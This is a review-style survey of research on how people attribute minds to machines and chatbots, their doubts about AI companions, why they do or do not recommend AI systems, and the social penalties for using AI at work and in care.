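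The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 on a seven-point scale and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't rating them higher on everything. Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people in a brain scanner and found a larger difference, 2.73 compared with 1.58 on a five-point scale. Thinking about the unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in a brain region people use to think about other minds. That region has other functions too, so the scans are only suggestive evidence.

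In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers were random, except that the researchers fixed how many would be "yes".

| Asimo's ten answers | How predictable it seemed (1–5) | How much of a mind it seemed to have (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 yes, 8 no | 3.79 | 1.26 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
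| 5 yes, 5 no | 2.42 | 1.87 |

Visitors saw more of a mind in Asimo the less predictable it seemed. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs, only those in the top and bottom rows differed reliably in how much of a mind they saw.

People may see more of a mind in a machine when they want to predict what it will do, just as they do when they find it unpredictable. In one study, 63 people watched clips of a robot that stopped partway through an action, for instance just after a person had struck it. Some participants earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted what it would do next. They saw more of a mind in the robot than people who only watched (2.20 compared with 1.65 on a seven-point scale), although its behaviour was the same. However, the paid group also had to make predictions, which might make people think about intentions even without the money.

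Finally, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to treat two of these as if they had humanlike minds and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt that they understood and could predict the two they had treated as having minds slightly better. Like Liu's questionnaire, the study measured this feeling without testing any predictions. Attributing a mind to something might even make people's predictions worse. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot refused a request because it was offended may apologise, when rewording the request to avoid a content filter would have worked.

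All these ratings were low, and most people did not think that an alarm clock was conscious. The experiments show that unpredictability moves people slightly toward seeing such a device as conscious.

The two accounts are compatible because the first is about what people do and the second is about what they believe. Someone can thank a chatbot out of habit while being certain that it has no mind. But the accounts differ on the effect of experience. If people see a mind in a machine because they can't predict what it will do, they should see less of one as the machine becomes familiar, while a purely automatic habit should persist. Heyselaar's result counts against a habit that never fades, but it doesn't directly support the second account because the experiment didn't measure how predictable people found the computer.

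### Before the first conversation

People may also be uncertain about a machine before it has done anything. Spence, Westerman and Edwards (2014) told some participants that they were about to interact with a robot and others that it would be a person. Those expecting a robot were more uncertain about the interaction. They also expected to like their partner less and to feel less like they were with somebody.

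The researchers' explanation is that people's script for conversation assumes the other party is human. Most adults know roughly how to start talking to a stranger, but not whether a robot will understand a greeting or expect one. These results are about expectations, so they don't conflict with the finding that people behave socially once a machine starts talking. But they suggest that people who have time to think about it don't see a robot as just another stranger.

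This early uncertainty may fade with use, as uncertainty reduction theory predicts. In *Navigating Virtual Bonds*, Elmaresa (2024) interviewed two chatbot users, who became less sceptical as they talked to their chatbots more. This is very little evidence, and longer relationships can bring new doubts.

### Doubts about a companion

Zhang and Xie recruited their 25 interviewees through Chinese social media. Nineteen were women, the average age was 26, and most described their relationship with a chatbot as romantic. Seventeen used ChatGPT, which many people think of as an office tool, and others used companion apps such as Character.AI.

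Many participants wavered on whether the chatbot could feel or choose anything. One woman asked ChatGPT why it kept insisting that it had chosen her when it presumably had to follow its code. Another participant knew that an algorithm had produced the affectionate words but was "still moved to the point of tears". Several, including one who asked, "Am I just deceiving myself?", suspected that they were talking to a reflection of themselves because the chatbot agreed with them so readily.

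These people reflected on their responses, which Zhang and Xie treat as a challenge to the first account. The challenge only partly succeeds. Crying at words one believes are empty looks very much like an automatic social response, and that account doesn't rule out reflecting on such responses afterwards. An interviewer who asks about moments of doubt will also hear a lot of reflection.

The interviews don't fully fit the second account either. Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers often malfunctioned were more likely to feel that the computer had a mind of its own. But malfunctions reminded Zhang and Xie's participants that the companion was a machine. One woman "downgraded" ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after a technical failure. The kind of failure may explain the difference. An alarm clock that runs away acts as an animal might, whereas a companion that repeats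 a stock phrase or loses track of the conversation acts as a friend wouldn't. People's expectations also differ, since hardly anyone expects a clock to have a mind, while these users had half accepted that the chatbot had one.

Their second worry was that the company might change the companion. Some updates turned a carefully customised character into a generic assistant with no memory of the relationship. Characters could also forget their past without an update. One man gave his Character.AI friend an injured leg, and the character later forgot the injury. Companions that had once joined in sexual role-play began to refuse with a standard disclaimer. One participant said that ChatGPT's blocked messages made it feel unsafe to share true feelings there, as uncertainty reduction theory would predict. The same participant had tried another app whose "girlfriend" professed attraction after only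 a few sentences, and took this as a way to sell a subscription.

Such changes have affected whole groups of users. Zhang and Xie cite the companion app Replika, whose maker removed erotic role-play in 2023 and restored it after an outcry. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users grieved as if they had lost a loved one.

The third worry was about what other people would think and what rules apply. One participant wondered why anyone with friends would chat to GPT, and felt a little ashamed. Others weren't sure whether having an AI partner was fair to a human partner. A woman on a role-played date was hurt when her AI partner chatted happily with another character, though she suspected she had set up its personality too vaguely.

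Participants dealt with these doubts in four ways:

- **Seeking information.** They asked the chatbot why it had written something, or looked for answers online. One woman traced a strange reply to her own settings and changed them.
- **Avoiding topics.** One man stopped asking whether he should quit his job, because the chatbot never grasped what he needed. Others learned which subjects triggered the filters and kept away from them.
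- **Adjusting expectations.** One participant had refused to correct or regenerate the chatbot's replies because doing so seemed to make the relationship less authentic. Treating the companion as a product made the conversations go more smoothly.
- **Leaving.** A woman gave up a shy male character on the app Xingye after its tone became more and more flirtatious. Another user stopped having AI partners altogether, tired of training a new one each time the last broke down.

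Only the first of these is an attempt to find out more. The second and third are closer to the tolerance view, because people keep the relationship and work around what they don't know. But avoiding a topic has a drawback. The man with doubts about his job still had them, and he had one fewer place to discuss them.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. All the participants spoke Chinese, and the researchers chose people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, which excluded anyone who found the idea of such a relationship absurd from the start.

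### Questions that a company can answer

Zhang and Xie recommend that companies warn users of major updates, explain what will change, and let them opt out where possible. This is a sensible response to the second worry, because the company knows when the update will happen and can test how it affects a character's memory and tone. A user who hears in advance can save old conversations, write down the character's settings, or decide not to invest more in the character. After the update, she can also check whether the company told the truth.

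The company that makes a companion chatbot can't look up whether it feels anything, because no test for sentience is generally accepted. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much either, because its makers can train it to affirm or deny having feelings. A description of how language models work gives users something to reason from, but people who accept the same description can still disagree about what it implies.

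Even a firm answer about what an AI system is might not change how a user feels. The participant who was moved to tears already believed that the words were only produced by an algorithm, so more evidence for that belief would not have explained the tears.

Some hard questions about a companion chatbot's nature include a smaller question that can be answered. "Does it miss me?" is hard to answer, but the company can easily say whether the chatbot keeps any record of the user between conversations. Zhang and Xie suggest letting users see and edit what a chatbot has stored, and showing when a reply draws on an earlier conversation. A user who knows that a tender remark came from a saved note may read it differently, whatever she thinks about consciousness.

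An update notice has limits. Owners of the Humane pin knew the shutdown date but could not prevent it. Zhang and Xie also did not test whether notices reduce distress, and some users might spend the week before an update dreading it.

### Machine, tool or companion

Even if information can't settle what an AI system is, the way people describe it might influence what users believe and do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator.

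In November 2024, 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. People who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 compared with 4.47) and for a set of capacities that included emotions, intentions and self-awareness (2.15 compared with 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities such as feeling tired were low in every group.

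The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but its effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers weren't only repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to these beliefs, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines or tools. Even after the companion video, the average viewer rated emotions and self-awareness near the bottom of the scale.

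Viewers of the companion video, who saw more of a mind in language models, trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77). This makes sense if people value different things in a companion and a tool.

Chen and colleagues tested reliance in August 2025 with 604 new participants. Some watched a video first and others did not. They all then answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

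The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but none of the videos detectably changed overall reliance. People in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time. The one difference was that people who had seen the machine video followed fewer of the contradictory answers, 57% compared with 62% across all the groups. They followed 87% of the consistent answers, compared with 85% across all the groups.

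The researchers suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine keeps people alert. They may be right, but alertness would not necessarily have helped in this experiment. Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so following fewer of the contradictory answers would not by itself have raised anyone's score. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error.

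Using the system also weakened some of the videos' effect. People who had seen the companion or tool video rated a language model's cognitive capacities lower if they had first answered the questions with Theta. After the companion video, the average rating fell from 5.83 to 5.41. A short session with an unreliable assistant may teach people more about its abilities than a video does, although using Theta did not detectably change their ratings of emotions or self-awareness.

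Product descriptions are an everyday way of telling people what a system is. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, wrote two descriptions for each of 16 imaginary products. One described the product in human-like terms, with words such as "know", "decide" or "tell", and the other used more technical language. The 954 participants chose between two products of the same type, such as two legal advisers or two drones, with one described each way.

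When asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is no reliable preference. The wording did matter for some types of product. For example, 70% of people preferred an app that recommends hobbies to one that recommends investments when the hobby app had the human-like description, compared with 58% when the investment app had it. (These percentages are calculated from the published counts.) The difference was similar for personal assistants.

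Participants' comments may explain why the wording usually mattered so little. Many chose the product that could do less harm if it failed, or the one that seemed to keep a human in charge. Some disliked both products and picked the less worrying one. A few didn't understand the technical descriptions at all, so plain mechanical language isn't always clearer.

The label "AI friend" made no detectable difference in Xu's experiment either. But none of these experiments measured the behavior that a word like "companion" seems most likely to affect. People who answered trivia with Theta had no occasion to confide in it or miss it, and the products that Inie and colleagues described did not exist. A fairer test would give people the same chatbot for several weeks under different descriptions, then compare what they disclosed to it and how they reacted when an update changed it.

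## Why people recommend an AI system to others or keep quiet about it

Someone who recommends an AI system to a friend risks her reputation if it works badly for him. She knows less about how well it will work for him than about how well it works for her, because he will ask it different things and may miss mistakes that she has learned to catch.

It can make sense to use an AI system every day and still hesitate to recommend it. If an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, someone who asks it 20 questions will typically get 19 right answers and one wrong one, and may be quite satisfied. If that person recommends it to 20 friends who each ask one important question, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one friend gets a wrong answer, with no right answers to weigh against it.

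### Asking people who have tried it

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described how new products and practices spread. People often hear about an innovation from the media or a salesperson but can't be sure it will work for them. According to Rogers, most of them settle this doubt by asking people like themselves who have already tried it. Someone who watches a stranger's video review of the Rabbit R1 before buying one is doing much the same.

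Personal recommendations work less well for AI systems. A friend who likes a chatbot's letters may know little about the quality of its tax advice, and an update may have changed the chatbot since she last used it. She may also not know how good its answers were. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers followed bad chatbots about as often as good ones. If they had recommended those chatbots, they would have passed on confidence they could not check.

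People who already use a system also ask each other about it. Gan, Li and Zhan analysed 1,772 posts and 3,021 comments from a Reddit forum about the companion app Replika. Users asked about chatbot behaviour that puzzled them, and others helped them interpret it. Some came to recognise patterns in the chatbot's behaviour and felt they could predict it. Berger and Calabrese described two strangers getting to know each other, but here a community was involved as well as the user and the AI.

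Forum users can together answer questions that a single user can't. If an AI companion such as Replika turns cold overnight, its user may wonder whether something she said or a setting she changed caused it. If hundreds of others report the same change on the same day, an update is the likely cause. But forum members can also agree on a wrong explanation, and their posts don't show whether their predictions came true. People who gave up on Replika are also less likely to be on the forum to warn others.

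### What people say they would recommend

Parks Associates' *Consumer AI Misses the Mark* suggests that many people who use generative AI are not keen to recommend it. In the last quarter of 2025, the market research firm surveyed 4,000 US households with internet access and calculated net promoter scores for several AI services. Customers rate how likely they are to recommend a product from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Smartphones scored 44, smart televisions 30 and home internet providers 6. The AI services averaged about −1, seven points below the internet providers.

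Yet nearly 60% of the people who used one of these services agreed that they "like, enjoy, and appreciate AI". The two results are compatible, because someone who likes a chatbot but gives it a 6 still lowers its score. Like national surveys of trust, these scores don't show why people don't recommend a service. Parks Associates mentions worries about privacy, ethics and the effects on society, but people can have these worries without doubting that the product works.

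Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, tested whether reading about AI makes people more willing to recommend it. They recruited 280 Italians through Prolific and had each person read a history of AI, a description of its technical characteristics and abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants who failed a comprehension check had to repeat this stage.

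Participants then imagined using six AI applications, two each in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. One application in each pair suggested options, and the other generated something new, such as a diet plan. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted each application, whether they would follow it, how likely they were to recommend it, and how willing they were to tell others they used it.

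The table shows how much each factor mattered, measured by an F ratio, which compares the differences between average ratings with those expected from chance alone. A ratio near 1 means the factor made no detectable difference.

| Factor | Trust | Following it | Recommending it | Telling others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that people read | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Suggesting or generating | 24.2 | 13.1 | 25.9 | 51.9 |
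| Medicine, insurance or relationships | 208.4 | 213.3 | 196.8 | 245.5 |

Reading either text about AI did not make people detectably more willing to recommend the applications than reading the tiramisu recipe did. The application's purpose mattered far more. People were most willing to recommend the insurance applications and least willing to recommend the relationship applications, which scored below the midpoint of the scale. For insurance and relationships, they preferred to recommend applications that suggested options over those that generated something. For medicine, they had no clear preference, perhaps because a generated diet plan seems much like a suggestion.

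This is evidence against the idea that general information about AI leads people to recommend it, but it is a weak test of the explanation view. A history of AI doesn't explain how an insurance application works, so reading one may not have reduced participants' doubts about the application. Guidi and colleagues didn't measure how uncertain people felt. Participants also found the technical text the hardest to understand. Because each person read only one text but rated all six applications, the experiment could detect an effect of the application more easily than an effect of the text.

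People's general attitude to AI predicted their willingness to recommend well, with each extra unit on the attitude measure going with about half a point more willingness (B = 0.49). Greater awareness of AI went with slightly less willingness (B = −0.15), though this result was only marginally significant. The direction matches the finding by Tully and colleagues that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. However, the model held attitude constant, so the awareness result compares people who like AI equally but differ in awareness. If awareness also makes people like AI more, its overall effect on recommending could be zero or positive.

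The ratings for recommending closely followed those for trust. People may recommend what they trust, but participants who had never used the applications may also have based both ratings on one general impression. No friend would act on their answers, so they had little reason to think about the risk to their reputation.

### Passing on an AI's answer

Very few experiments make people more or less uncertain about an AI system and then measure whether they recommend it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) came close. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults nine answers that Google's AI had written to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted each answer and whether they would share it with a friend interested in the question.

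One group saw plain answers labelled as AI-generated. The table shows how the ratings in the other five groups differed from theirs.

| What people saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlights showing uncertainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
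| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

All these effects are small. Google's explanation of the strengths and weaknesses of AI search made no difference on average, but it did make people who had never used generative AI or had no college degree more willing to share. References also made people more willing to share, but broken and irrelevant links had as much effect as good ones.

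The first row suggests that people hold AI to a higher standard when they pass an answer on. Calling the text an ordinary search result made people more willing to share it, but their trust differed only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a similar result. All its participants read advice that ChatGPT had written, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew ChatGPT had written it were less inclined to say that others should follow it.

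The highlights were the only treatment that expressed doubt about particular claims. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Li and Aral write that highlighting made people less willing to share in both cases, but in their results the drop seems to come from the orange-only answers. People were 0.49 points less willing to share those than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, answers with both colours scored about 0.07 points above plain answers, and orange-only answers about 0.42 below. No answers had only green highlights, so the experiment can't show how willing people are to share when an AI expresses only confidence.

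Other users' opinions also mattered, as Rogers would have expected. The last row of the table covers both answers that 65% to 95% of users had supposedly found helpful and answers that only 5% to 35% had. People were 0.29 points less willing to share the answers with the lower percentages. The researchers had picked the percentages at random, so people were responding to ratings that were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

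Sharing an answer is different from recommending the system that wrote it. A friend who receives an answer with orange highlights can see which parts are doubtful, and she risks being misled only by that answer. If she starts using the system, she will rely on answers that the recommender has never seen. Researchers could test recommendation better by giving people the same assistant for a few weeks, telling only some of them how often it is right, and counting how many invitations each group sends to friends.

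### Users who talk about ChatGPT

Surveys can at least cover systems people have actually used. In *Generative AI, why, how, and outcomes*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 671 ChatGPT users in Vietnam, starting about a month after the chatbot's release. They asked how often people used it for six kinds of task, whether they meant to continue, and whether they recommended it to others.

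They then fitted a path model, in which each coefficient shows how strongly one answer predicts another with the other predictors held constant. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to recommend it (0.26), and so were people who intended to continue using it (0.40). Trust did not predict use (−0.03).

Trust predicted word of mouth better than use did in this sample, although the researchers never tested a path from trust to word of mouth. Word of mouth had a correlation of 0.47 with trust and 0.36 with use. When trust, use and the intention to continue using the system are combined to predict word of mouth, the coefficients we calculate from the published correlations are about 0.29 for trust, 0.18 for use and 0.32 for the intention to continue.

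Trust in ChatGPT and use of it had a correlation of 0.29, but this link disappeared once the model included other predictors, such as whether people expected ChatGPT to help them work better. People who trusted ChatGPT more also tended to expect more help from it, so trust may still influence use by raising that expectation.

Word of mouth had its highest correlation, 0.59, with social influence, which is how much people feel that those who matter to them want them to use ChatGPT. People may recommend it because their friends approve, or they may persuade their friends first and then notice the approval. They may also belong to circles where everyone is talking about it.

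The researchers' model assumes that using ChatGPT leads people to recommend it, but the survey can't confirm this because each person answered it only once. Someone who has praised ChatGPT to colleagues may use it more to live up to her own praise, and enthusiasm for new technology could increase both use and recommendations. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to try ChatGPT very early, so the survey missed people whose doubts had kept them away.

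### Being judged for using AI

People who recommend an AI system usually reveal that they use it, which can hurt their reputation. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. An earlier poster, Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), found that people who did not use AI were less likely to hire candidates who did, even when they were rewarded for hiring well.

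This reluctance can come from social concerns rather than doubts about the AI. In *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif told PsyPost that she became interested in the subject after talking to employees who hesitated to use AI because of social dynamics, not because of problems with its output.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether such worries change what people do. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort images with advice from an AI. They earned $10, and the best 30% could return for twice the pay. A human resources specialist would help decide who returned. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

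Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they followed the AI's advice less often without getting better at choosing which advice to follow.

These workers had little reason to be unsure how they would be judged. Almog had told all of them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be if they did the same task again with AI advice. Some also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but this did not make them follow the AI's advice more often. They seem to have expected to lose credit for using AI whatever the official criteria.

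The workers' fear of being marked down for following the AI was reasonable. When some of them returned to rate others, they gave lower ratings to people who followed it more, even though they earned more if the people they rated highly did well. Taking the AI's advice three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Other studies also found that people think less of AI users, even when their work is the same. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed the engineer had used AI. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to put a colleague forward for a project if the colleague admitted using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same.

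Patients may react in the same way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. But part of the difference could be a reward for not using AI, because people may credit a doctor who advertises that she never uses it with giving personal attention.

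University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people object more to using AI for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explained that using AI for a social task suggests the user cares less about it. Participants in Guidi's experiment seem to have anticipated this judgement, since they were least willing to tell others about using AI for personal relationships.

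Hiding the use of AI may not be safer than disclosing it, because people may also object to the secrecy. In Purcell, Dong and colleagues' *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023), 477 people in the UK rated tools that use AI to alter someone's writing, voice or appearance. They found open use more acceptable than secret use (3.41 compared with 2.72 on a five-point scale), but they had judged the two side by side. When 765 Americans each judged only one, the difference was small and could be due to chance (57 compared with 54 on a 100-point scale). People may care about secrecy mainly when something draws their attention to it.

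The Americans also thought that others were much more likely to use such tools than they were (71 compared with 40). Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use them. In a representative sample, the two averages should be about equal if everyone judges correctly, so at least one of them is wrong. But people may instead have understated their own likely use, and the researchers didn't measure actual use. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, also notes that the data date from 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools came into wide use.

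None of these studies measured whether fear of being judged stops people from recommending AI systems. It probably does in some workplaces, which would weaken the process Rogers described, because people with doubts can't consult colleagues who hide their experience. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that freelancers have a particular reason to hide their use of AI, since their future work depends on clients' public reviews. A freelancer who has learned which parts of a job a chatbot does well may keep this from her clients, but she can still tell another freelancer in private or post it on a forum under a made-up name.
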